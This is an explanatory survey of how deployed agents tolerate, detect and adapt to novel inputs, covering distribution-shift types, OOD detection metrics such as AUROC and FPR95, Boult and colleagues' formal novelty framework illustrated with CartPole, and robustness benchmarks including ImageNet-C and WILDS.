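# Novelty in the Open World: How Deployed Agents Tolerate, Detect and Adapt to Unfamiliar Inputs

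## What changes when an agent leaves the laboratory

An autonomous agent senses its surroundings, keeps an internal estimate of them and selects actions to carry out a task. Self-driving cars and underwater survey vehicles are agents. An image classifier is a simpler agent whose only action is to report a label. Engineers usually develop agents on a fixed dataset or in a simulator, test them on a held-back part of the same material, and then deploy them where they encounter things the material did not contain. Researchers call these things novelties, which roughly means situations sufficiently unlike everything in the agent's past experience.

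*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates three problems an agent faces outside the laboratory. Tolerance means maintaining task performance when a familiar input is perturbed, without changing the agent. Detection means reporting that an input or situation contains something new. Adaptation means changing the agent's model, plan or policy after deployment so that its performance recovers.

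A wheeled robot that delivers parcels along the pavements of one city can face three problems that call for different behaviour. Suppose its engineers trained its camera system on several months of street images, with labels for things such as pedestrians, bicycles and bins. If raindrops on the lens blur the view, the robot should still recognise a pedestrian (tolerance). If a storm has brought down a power line across the pavement, the robot should report something unfamiliar, because the training images contain no fallen power lines and none of the labels fits (detection). If it carried on as it does in the rain, it would drive over the line. If the city has installed a new kind of gate, which opens only after a vehicle presses a low bar and backs away, detecting the gate is not enough, and the robot has to change its plan to deliver its parcels (adaptation).

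### The closed-world assumption

Most machine learning rests on the closed-world assumption that designers know in advance every class, object and rule the system will meet. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines this assumption strictly, requiring test inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from that distribution are *in-distribution* (ID), and inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Under this definition, a wet lens breaks the assumption if the engineers collected all their training images in dry weather. The formal definition in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) is looser, excluding only new classes and allowing other changes in the data.

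In the laboratory, training and test data come from the same distribution because a researcher shuffles one data set, trains the agent on most of it and tests it on the rest. The test result therefore estimates how well the agent will perform on more data from that distribution.

Deployment removes that guarantee, sometimes all at once. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal work that strays into a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and near a volcanic vent, upward currents push it and chemical reactions degrade its batteries. Only some of these problems come from unknown objects. The distorted sonar corrupts what the vehicle senses, and the currents change where a given thrust takes it.

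*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious break between training and deployment. A vision model for a self-driving car typically trains on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather. On any one trip, the car sees the same kind of weather in every frame for an hour. Each frame may closely resemble some training images, but the sequence is nothing like a random sample from the training set. A robot's own behavior can also shift its inputs. If engineers gather data with a slow, cautious drone and then fly it aggressively, other aircraft and people will react in ways the data do not cover.

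Sinha and colleagues report that larger and more varied training sets are among the changes that most often improve performance under shifted conditions. However, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, considered adding out-of-distribution examples to the training set and objected that there can be infinitely many of them.

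### Where novelty enters the agent's loop

Boult and colleagues describe an agent's operation as a loop. At time *t* the world is in state *w*ₜ. A perceptual operator *P*, which covers the sensors and any fixed processing of their signals, converts that state into an observation *x*ₜ = *P*(*w*ₜ), the agent's only access to the world. A recognition function takes the observation and the agent's current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action *a*ₜ. The action moves the world to its next state, *w*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*w*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is the transition function, and the loop repeats.

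Novelty can enter at every link:

- **The world.** The power line is a new object in the street.
- **The sensor.** Rain on the lens alters *P* while the street stays as it was. Boult and colleagues give the similar case of a transmission glitch that makes a familiar, motionless scene look new. The reverse also happens: a change outside the sensor's reach leaves *x*ₜ untouched, and the agent cannot respond to it directly.
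- **The internal state.** The recognition function may find no state that fits the power line. It may also file the line under "shadow", in which case no later step in the loop will register a problem.
- **The effect of actions.** On wet leaves the same braking command takes the robot further than before, because *T* has changed.

The loop also shows why a robot is in a worse position than a classifier. A classifier can decline to answer and leave the case to a person, but Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even after an alarm. They also note that a fallback can itself do harm. For example, a drone that lands because its vision has become unreliable could land on a busy road.

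### Three kinds of shift

Sinha and colleagues concede that the field has no generally agreed definition of OOD data. Most authors use the same notation, however, to describe how data can change. An input, such as a camera image, is *x*, and the correct answer, such as the label "pedestrian", is *y*. The training data come from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*).

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), that leaves the relationship between inputs and correct answers, *p*(*y* | *x*), unchanged. It happens, for example, when rain gets on a camera lens or when a drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

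*Semantic shift* is the arrival of inputs whose correct labels are outside the set that the model can output. Yang and colleagues write it as *P*(*Y*) ≠ *P*′(*Y*), meaning that the distribution of labels differs between training and use. The inequality also covers a milder change, in which familiar labels occur in new proportions, as when a pedestrian detector is deployed in a country with more pedestrians. Statisticians call that label shift or prior probability shift.

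The boundary between covariate shift and semantic shift therefore depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues imagine a training class "animal" that contains only dogs and chickens. A tiger would be new to the model, but "animal" would still be the right answer. Similarly, if the engineers had given the delivery robot a catch-all class "obstacle", the power line would be a strange-looking obstacle that the robot needed to tolerate. The labels matter even more for vision-language models, which place images and text in one space so that an image can be compared with class names. Such a model may have processed thousands of pictures of power lines during its original training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an OOD input for these models as one that belongs to none of the classes named by the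 user, whatever the training data contained.

When the world responds differently to an agent's actions, the transition function has changed, even if every image looks normal. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose actuators slowly wear out until its learned model of its flight is dangerously wrong. In the same notation, if *x* is the current state together with the chosen action and *y* is the next state, then *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed. This is called concept shift or, especially when it happens gradually, concept drift. The new gate on the robot's route combines two kinds of shift, because it is an object without a label and it works by a rule that the planner does not contain.

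What a system should do with an unfamiliar input depends partly on the kind of shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, describes the ideal as being robust to covariate shift and able to identify semantic shift. Yang and colleagues treat this as the mainstream view but allow exceptions. In medical image classification, for example, designers may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data, including blurred images.

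### Neighbouring detection tasks

Several research communities study detection under different names, and the same word can refer to different tasks in different papers. The table follows the distinctions of Yang and colleagues and adds concept drift.

| Task | What it looks for | What the method has to work with | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Items that differ markedly from the majority | The whole collection at once, with no split into training and test | An indoor photograph among the stored street images |
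| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a predefined "normal" | Normal examples, treated as one group | A crack in a wheel housing, found at inspection |
| Open-set recognition | Inputs from unknown classes, while still naming the known ones | Labelled examples of the known classes | The fallen power line |
| OOD detection | Inputs from a different distribution, in practice mostly unknown classes | Labelled examples, and sometimes extra outlier data | The fallen power line |
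| Concept drift detection | A changed relation between inputs and correct answers | A stream of inputs and outcomes over time | A kerb marking that used to permit stopping and now forbids it |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection share an example because they solve the same problem. They differed mostly in how researchers built the tests. An open-set test splits one data set by class, for example with six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown, while an OOD test takes its unfamiliar inputs from another data set. Miyai and colleagues searched leading venues up to June 2024 for open-set papers that used vision-language models and found none. By then, OOD detection researchers had adopted the open-set way of building tests.

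The other names are less settled. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an outlier as an improbable member of the normal distribution itself, which is narrower than the definition in the table, and notes that some studies use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. An outlier need not be new. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's but unsurprising. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on familiar inputs, such as a pedestrian in plain view whom the robot labels a bicycle.

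### From an image to a score

Many detectors start from an ordinary trained classifier. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers inside the network that represent the image are its *features*, and detectors usually take them from the next-to-last layer. The last layer combines them, with learned weights, into one raw number for each class, the *logit*. A function called softmax then converts the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ into probabilities:

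*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

Suppose the robot's classifier has three classes (pedestrian, bicycle and bin) and the power line produces logits of 4, 1 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so the probability of "pedestrian" is 54.6 / 60.0, or 0.91. The three probabilities must add up to one, so none is left for "none of these", and the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a network trained to read handwritten digits was given random noise, its top probability averaged 91%.

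A detector reduces the network's response to a single number, the *score*, and compares it with a threshold. The score may be the top probability, the largest logit or some distance between features. Liang and colleagues, like most authors, treat a high score as a sign of familiarity, so the detector accepts an image as ID if its score is above the threshold and otherwise flags it as OOD.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

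To illustrate what the usual measures count, suppose the robot's detector has scored 20 familiar frames and 5 that contain something new.

| Frames | Scores (higher means more familiar) |
|---|---|
| 20 familiar | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.40 |
| 5 novel | 0.89, 0.72, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The familiar frame scores higher in 10 of the 20 pairs that include the novel frame at 0.89, in 17 of those with 0.72, in 19 each for 0.55 and 0.45, and in all 20 for 0.30. That makes 85 of the 100 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, Hendrycks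 and Gimpel could obtain an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise that their network labelled with 91% confidence, since real digits mostly scored even higher.

AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, but a deployed robot has to use a specific one to decide which frames to flag. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 familiar frames and flags one, so its *false-alarm rate*, the share of ID inputs that it flags as novel, is 5%. It also accepts two of the five novel frames, or 40%. This is the *FPR95*, the false positive rate (the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar) at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

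In the usual definition of FPR95, "positive" means familiar, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector let through, such as a missed power line. The name misleads people because in everyday talk about alarms a false positive is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate at the FPR95 threshold is 5% for every detector, by definition. Liang and colleagues reported that their method cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and unfamiliar images cropped from another collection. The improvement came entirely from missing fewer novel inputs. The older method had a high AUROC of 0.953 in the same test, even though it passed more than a third of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

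Reducing misses increases false alarms. At a threshold of 0.73, the robot's detector misses one novel frame in five and flags 15% of the familiar ones. To catch the novel frame at 0.89 as well, it has to flag half of the familiar ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on, among other things, how often novel inputs appear, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) gives the usual definition as a formula, with ID inputs as the positive class, but some papers reverse this convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead makes OOD inputs the positive class, so its false positive rate measures false alarms at the threshold that catches a chosen share of the novel inputs. If that share is 95%, the robot's detector must catch all five novel frames, and its false positive rate is 50%, compared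 with 40% under the usual definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. Readers therefore need to check which group the 95% refers to before comparing two such figures. AUROC avoids this confusion because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

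## How novelty is defined, and how the three problems differ

A researcher has to decide which inputs are novel before calculating an AUROC. Benchmark designers usually go by the data set or class an image came from, but the decision is harder for an agent that acts in the world. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, is the conference version of the paper that separates tolerance, detection and adaptation. It opens with some awkward cases. A change may be noticeable but make no difference to the task. A change may hurt performance even though the agent cannot perceive it. Or a random sensor error may put the agent into an unexpected state even though the world has not changed. Their framework classes all of these as kinds of novelty, each with its own name.

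### Experience, dissimilarity and regret

The framework builds on the loop of world state *w*, perceptual operator *P* and observation *x*, with *f* as the recognition function. The "world" can be small, such as the region of space and time that matters to the task.

Boult and colleagues add to this loop a record of *experience*, *E*ₜ, which lists the world states the agent has met up to time *t*. The record is outside the agent and does not depend on what the agent remembers. If the delivery robot passed a fallen power line last winter and stored nothing about it, the line is still part of its experience.

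A *dissimilarity* function compares two states and returns zero or a positive number. One such function, *D*ᵂ, compares the world states themselves, and another, *D*ᴼ, compares what the sensors would pick up from them. Both depend on the task, so two streets that differ only in their shop signs can have a dissimilarity of zero for a delivery robot. A difference counts as novelty when it exceeds the function's threshold, δᵂ or δᴼ.

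*Regret* is the loss an agent incurs beyond that of the best available action, and an evaluator can assign it only after the agent has acted. World regret depends on the full state of the world. Observation regret depends on the sensor data and is measured against the best agent with the same data. Agent regret is specific to one agent, which may do worse than that best agent.

Boult and colleagues write of "theories" of novelty, in the plural, because each choice of these functions and thresholds gives a different theory, and any task has infinitely many such theories.

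### World, observation and agent novelty

With these parts the main definitions are short. Let *w*′ be the current world state.

- **World novelty:** the smallest value of *D*ᵂ(*w*, *w*′), over all *w* in *E*ₜ₋₁, is greater than δᵂ. The state is unlike everything the agent has met.
- **Observation novelty:** the smallest value of *D*ᴼ(*w*, *w*′), over all *w* in *E*ₜ₋₁, is greater than δᴼ. The state looks, through the agent's sensors, unlike everything it has met.
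- **Agent novelty:** *f*(*x*) falls in *N*, the set of internal states that stand for "this is new", or *f* can find no state for *x* at all.

The first two definitions use the minimum dissimilarity, so one close match is enough to rule out novelty. For example, a scene with dissimilarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to three earlier scenes is not novel if the threshold is 0.5.

Agent novelty depends only on whether the agent finds a state for what it observes, even if that state is wrong. If a robot classifies the power line as a shadow, the line is a world novelty and an observation novelty but not an agent novelty. Novelty also does not require a new object. If the description of the world includes how often things occur, a rise in the number of pedestrians can be a world novelty.

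The framework has names for cases where the three verdicts disagree. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) provides concrete examples by applying the framework to a system that transcribes scanned handwriting and identifies the writer.

| Subtype | Pattern | Example from handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | A new character that the system marks as unknown |
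| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | A change in the microscopic composition of the paper |
| Faux | No world novelty, but observation or agent novelty | Camera noise that makes a familiar page look new |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | A new character that the system transcribes as a known one |

Two more subtypes are defined by regret. A *managed* novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. Prijatelj and colleagues give the example of a text in a new language with a familiar alphabet, where the change of language hardly affects character transcription. A *nuisance* novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly. Their example is a stain that the system keeps reading as a character, although the stain matters little to the page.

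Other authors use "nuisance" more loosely. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, apply it to anything new that is irrelevant to the task and that a system should tolerate, such as a dancer wearing a shirt in an unfamiliar colour, or a picture that is rotated because someone knocked over the camera. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a hypothetical agent that meets a missile that flies 51 km, when its world model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. It suggests this might be a nuisance novelty because the extra kilometre would probably not affect the agent. Under the formal definition, however, a change that causes little regret on either measure is "managed". Boult and colleagues are not entirely consistent either, since their full table of subtypes includes "managed faux" novelties while their text reserves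 "managed" for world novelties.

### The CartPole example

CartPole is a simulated task in which a cart carries a hinged pole and an agent pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to stop the pole from falling. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the length of the pole (1.0), the force of a push (10) and any steady horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). *P* gives the agent only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

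Boult and colleagues built a simple agent that looks one step ahead. It simulates both pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright and at rest. The agent is non-adaptive, meaning that it never revises its simulator's values for gravity and the other hidden quantities.

A plain distance between world states would be a poor measure of dissimilarity here, because it would change with the units and could treat a new starting position as a novelty. The paper compares predictions instead. It takes an observed state *x* that the agent meets in the new world *w*′, applies the action that would be best in the old world *w*, and works out what would happen next in each:

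*D*ᴼ(*w*, *w*′) = average over *x* of (next observation in *w* − next observation in *w*′)²

This is the average squared error the old agent makes when it predicts the new world. It is zero for two runs of the same world that start differently. It is asymmetric, because the actions come from the old world and the states from the new one.

The prediction error, averaged over 20 starting states, grew as the true push force or horizontal force moved away from the value the agent assumed. But with reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force, the agent balanced the pole as well as before. Changes to the push force made it fail only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. A steady horizontal force, however, lowered the agent's reward, and a larger force lowered it more.

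The paper plots no prediction error for gravity, but the standard equations of motion show how the agent's predictions can be wrong without doing harm. Suppose the pole is at rest and leans 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right, and gravity has doubled to 19.6. The agent, which still assumes 9.8, predicts that a push to the right will swing the pole back towards upright at 0.28 radians per second and that a push to the left will tip it further over at 0.31. The true figures are 0.26 and 0.32. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes could detect these errors, but pushing right is the better choice at either gravity.

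A steady horizontal force matters more because it changes the effect of each push. With a force of 6 to the right, the total force on the cart is 16 when the agent pushes right and only 4 when it pushes left, but the agent still assumes 10 for both. Whether a novelty is detectable is therefore separate from whether it is harmful, at least in this task. The result may be partly due to the agent having only two actions. A wrong value for gravity could reduce performance more if the agent also chose how hard to push.

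Boult and colleagues propose regret as the test of harm. They put the agent that was optimal in the old world into the new one and compare its loss ℓ with that of the best action there:

*R*ᴼ(*x*, *a*ᵒˡᵈ) = ℓ(*x*, *a*ᵒˡᵈ) − ℓ(*x*, *a*ᵇᵉˢᵗ)

The loss is 1 if the pole or cart passes its limit at the next step and 0 otherwise. The paper concludes that if the regret is zero, the novelty does not affect performance and the agent can ignore it. If the regret is positive, the agent could do better by learning about the change.

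Regret can be zero even when a novelty makes the task impossible. If the horizontal force exceeds 10, no push can overcome it and the pole falls whatever the agent does. Regret is then zero because even the best agent would fail. An alarm might still be valuable, because a person could step in.

### Whether a novelty has to do harm

Some definitions require that a novelty harm the agent. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which concerns agents that plan with a symbolic model of their domain, defines a novelty as new entities, states, operators and predicates that bring the agent to an impasse, in which it can still produce a plan but the plan fails when carried out. Under that definition, the change in gravity was not a novelty for the CartPole agent.

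DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of the work on novelty in agents through its SAIL-ON programme, which used a broader definition. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the programme's original call for proposals defined novel situations as those that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" in an agent's model of the external world. Such a violation may or may not matter to the agent's task.

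The broader view is more useful for designing agents, because an agent usually cannot tell at first whether a change is harmful. Boult and colleagues themselves warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, since novel states can affect the task unpredictably. If the definition required a failed plan, the robot could report novelty only after something had gone wrong.

### The three problems in the framework's terms

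Boult and colleagues name tolerance, detection and adaptation but do not define them in their own symbols. The following mapping is an interpretation.

An agent *tolerates* a novelty if its regret stays low while *f* stays the same. The CartPole agent tolerates a change in gravity. It does not have to notice the change, so it may ignore a novelty that it tolerates perfectly.

An agent *detects* a novelty if its internal state falls in *N* when, and only when, there is a world novelty. A miss is an ignored novelty, and a false alarm is a faux novelty. Detection does not depend on regret, so a perfect detector would report the doubled gravity even though the agent needs to do nothing about it.

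An agent *adapts* if it reduces its regret by changing *f*, or the model inside it. This is possible only when the agent has some regret to reduce, as when a moderate horizontal force acts on the cart. Boult and colleagues suggest an adaptive version of their agent that would estimate the hidden quantities from its observations and use those estimates in its simulations.

| | Tolerance | Detection | Adaptation |
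|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep regret low without changing the model | Make the agent's verdict match the world | Lower regret by changing the model, plan or policy |
| Information needed | Before deployment, some idea of how familiar inputs may vary | A summary of familiar inputs, and a threshold | After the change, evidence of what now works, such as outcomes, rewards or labels |
| Measure of success | Task performance on perturbed inputs compared with clean ones | AUROC, FPR95, false-alarm rate, time to detection | How far and how fast performance recovers |
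| Typical failure | A confident mistake, such as missing a pedestrian in the rain | A missed power line, or an alarm at a wet leaf | Slow recovery, or a repair to the wrong part of the model |

The information row explains much of the difference in difficulty. Engineers can prepare for rain by collecting or simulating wet images, but the possible unfamiliar objects are endless, so a detector has to work mainly from what is familiar. The new gate is harder still because no old images show how it opens, and the robot has to learn this through trial, observation or help from a person.

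Good performance on one problem is weak evidence about another, and a badly designed test can fail to separate them. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is a set of physical reasoning tasks based on Angry Birds. Each novelty is designed so that the old solution no longer works, which forces the agent to adapt. This makes detection trivial, because the agent only has to notice that it has started to fail. Measuring detection properly would take separate trials in which the old solution still works. Gamage and colleagues leave those out because they consider adaptation more important for an agent that has a task to perform.

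That ranking makes sense in a game, where a failed attempt does little harm, but a delivery robot needs to detect a power line before the line causes a failure. The problems can also conflict, since training a network to ignore unfamiliar details may cause a detector to miss them.

Langley instead divides the agent into components that perform the task, monitor for departures from expectation, diagnose which part of the agent's knowledge is at fault, and repair that part. Monitoring corresponds to detection, while diagnosis and repair are both part of adaptation. Detecting that an underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, for example, doesn't show whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller, which require different repairs. No component handles tolerance, because Langley's problem begins with a change that has already degraded performance.

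### Novelty as a transformation of the environment

Langley also describes novelty from the other side. Instead of asking whether a state is unlike an agent's experience, he lists the ways in which an environment can change. He treats an environment as a setting in space and time that contains structures, which processes alter within certain constraints. Each part can undergo a transformation:

- **Spatio-temporal:** the space grows or shrinks, or a property that varies across it changes, as when an ocean current reverses.
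- **Structural:** categories of object appear or disappear, or their attributes change.
- **Process:** a mechanism starts, stops or runs at a new rate. Hail begins to fall, or a sensor develops a blind spot.
- **Constraint:** the laws, goals or norms change, such as the temperature above which a reaction occurs or the rules of a race.

An experimenter can use such a list, which Boult's definitions lack, to generate tests. Langley's version is an outline without a formal language. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) supplies one, based on the notation planning researchers use to describe actions and their effects. It defines 30 elementary changes to an environment's dynamics, which can be combined in sequence, and further changes to how the environment generates starting situations and scores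 performance. In CartPole, for example, one sequence gives every agent a budget of 100 and deducts the force of each push from it. The paper also includes formal tests for the eight types of novelty that SAIL-ON distinguished.

Molineaux and colleagues define a novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Boult and colleagues define it as a difference between a state and one agent's experience. Liu and colleagues also consider novelty specific to the agent. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents that combine planning and learning, goes further by making novelty depend on what the agent can perceive and understand. Molineaux and colleagues object that if novelty depends on the agent, researchers can compare two agents on the "same" novelty only if the agents have had identical experiences. This objection matters to anyone running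 a competition, but the robot's own history matters more to someone about to deploy a single robot.

Boult and colleagues make a stronger claim against the generative approach, naming Langley. They argue that any theory that works by constructing novelties must be incomplete, because a defined set of worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world. Their own definitions are implicit, just as an equation *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0 specifies the points of a curve without providing a way to draw it.

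Molineaux and colleagues, by contrast, claim to describe "formally and completely" a space of transformations over a general class of environments. Both claims can be true, because a description can be complete within a language that cannot express everything. Molineaux and colleagues admit that their language does not describe what an agent can observe, so it cannot represent raindrops on a lens or a robot losing its satellite positioning signal. Langley's informal list does allow for changes in perception, so this gap comes from the formal language rather than the idea of transformations.

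The incompleteness argument also applies, in a weaker form, to the framework it is meant to favour. Anyone applying Boult's definitions must choose the variables that describe the world and the function that compares them. A change in an omitted variable has a dissimilarity of zero, so it does not count as novel. Boult and colleagues accept that the world may change in ways that violate even the oracle's assumptions, and they allow that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions. In practice, a tester needs some generator of novelties. The incompleteness argument implies that success on the generated changes does not guarantee success on changes the generator could not produce.

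### What only an oracle can compute

A deployed agent lacks the knowledge needed to apply these definitions. World novelty depends on the full record of experience and on *D*ᵂ, and Boult and colleagues say that only an oracle, an imagined observer with access to both, can establish it. World regret also requires the oracle. In practice the agent also lacks the true *D*ᴼ, so it must learn an approximation from data or use one its programmers wrote.

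Even a robot's own regret is uncertain, because the best decision on limited information can turn out badly. If the robot chooses the sensible route and meets a parade, it may wrongly conclude that it made a mistake.

In experiments, labels replace the oracle. Prijatelj and colleagues treat a page as novel when its labels show a character, writer or page appearance that is new to the system, and they measure transcription regret by counting errors against the correct text. This makes the framework usable in a laboratory, but it restricts world novelty to what the labels record. Boult and colleagues expect particular difficulty when an input that could have many labels has only one, especially if that label refers to a small part of the scene. For example, a street photograph labelled only "bin" may also contain the collection's first fallen power line, which the label would not record.

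The framework also leaves the thresholds open. Boult and colleagues say only that they depend on the task and on what users require. In the missile example, a threshold of zero would make the 51 km flight and almost every later flight a novelty, since real quantities always vary a little. A high threshold would hide a gradual change until it had become large. Prijatelj and colleagues accept that no universal theory is possible, because each domain needs its own measures of dissimilarity and regret.

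The framework is therefore more a template for stating problems than a theory that experiments could refute. It does yield some predictions, chiefly that novelties will be harder to handle when world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity disagree. The CartPole experiments hardly test this. Boult and colleagues describe a clear case, a second cart that the agent cannot see, but report no results for it.

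Later work has extended the framework beyond CartPole, and a 2024 book by Boult and colleagues presents it as covering machine learning, symbolic reasoning, and control and planning. The framework is harder to apply to agents built on large language models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies such agents working at a computer's command line, cites both Langley and Boult but notes that much of the earlier research used structured world models and separate components for detecting novelty. In a language-model agent, the assumptions and strategies are largely implicit in the sequence of commands it issues and responses it receives. Such an agent may have no identifiable set *N* of internal states that mean "this is new", so an evaluator would have to infer agent novelty from what the agent writes and does.

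## Tolerating perturbations

Rain, dusk and a bumped lens change the images from a delivery robot's camera, even on familiar streets. To measure tolerance, researchers perturb familiar inputs and record how far the unchanged model's performance falls.

### Corrupted images

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned its validation images into a test of tolerance called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, frost on the lens and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. A separate set of corruptions for use during development includes "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens. They discourage training on the test corruptions, because a network can learn those particular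 effects and then look more tolerant than it is.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by dividing each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption *c*, the *corruption error* is

CE(*c*) = (*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)) / (*A*(1, *c*) + … + *A*(5, *c*))

where *E*(*s*, *c*) is the network's error rate at severity *s* and *A*(*s*, *c*) is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

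Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% as the severity rises, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The classifier's corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 250 / 350, or 71%. It is below 100% only because the classifier is more accurate on clean images, getting 24% of them wrong while AlexNet gets 44% wrong. Subtracting each network's clean error from every term gives 130 / 130, or 100%, because fog raised both networks' error rates by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this second ratio the relative corruption error.

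The real figures for ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, follow the same pattern. Its 15 corruption errors, rounded to whole percentages, give

(80 + 82 + 83 + 75 + 89 + 78 + 80 + 78 + 75 + 66 + 57 + 71 + 85 + 77 + 77) / 15 = 76.9

ResNet-50's published mCE, calculated from unrounded values, is 76.7%. Its relative mCE is 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that tolerance itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Some larger models did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

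A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences of an image that changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed gradually, a smaller network, ResNet-18, switched its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A robot with that weakness could fail to recognise a pedestrian for a frame or two, even without fog.

### Natural shifts and changed rules

Real shifts usually change several things at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose examples come from identifiable *domains*, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. In some datasets, the test domains are new. The wildlife dataset, for example, has about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the model has to name animals in pictures from cameras that were not in its training set. In others, every test domain also occurs in training but in a different proportion, and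 the model is scored on its worst domain. One model that classified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score was 32.8%.

Koh and colleagues chose shifts for WILDS that cause a large drop in performance. They left out several candidates, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places, because performance barely fell. WILDS therefore shows how much a realistic shift can lower a model's performance, but not how often drops that large occur.

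Fixed agents can also be tested under changed conditions in games. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 10 for two-player poker after changing the payoffs or the rules, for example by making a straight beat a flush. They scored each strategy by its average result against all the others. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the average score over all strategies stays at 0.5 whatever the change, and a strategy can keep its score because its opponents got worse too. Kejriwal and colleagues measure the disruption a rule change causes by the average absolute change in score over all pairs of players.

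### Accuracy on the line

In classical theory, the distance between the original and shifted distributions limits how much a model's accuracy can differ between them. Unless that distance is small, two models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy could still differ widely on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much tighter pattern. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its ID accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

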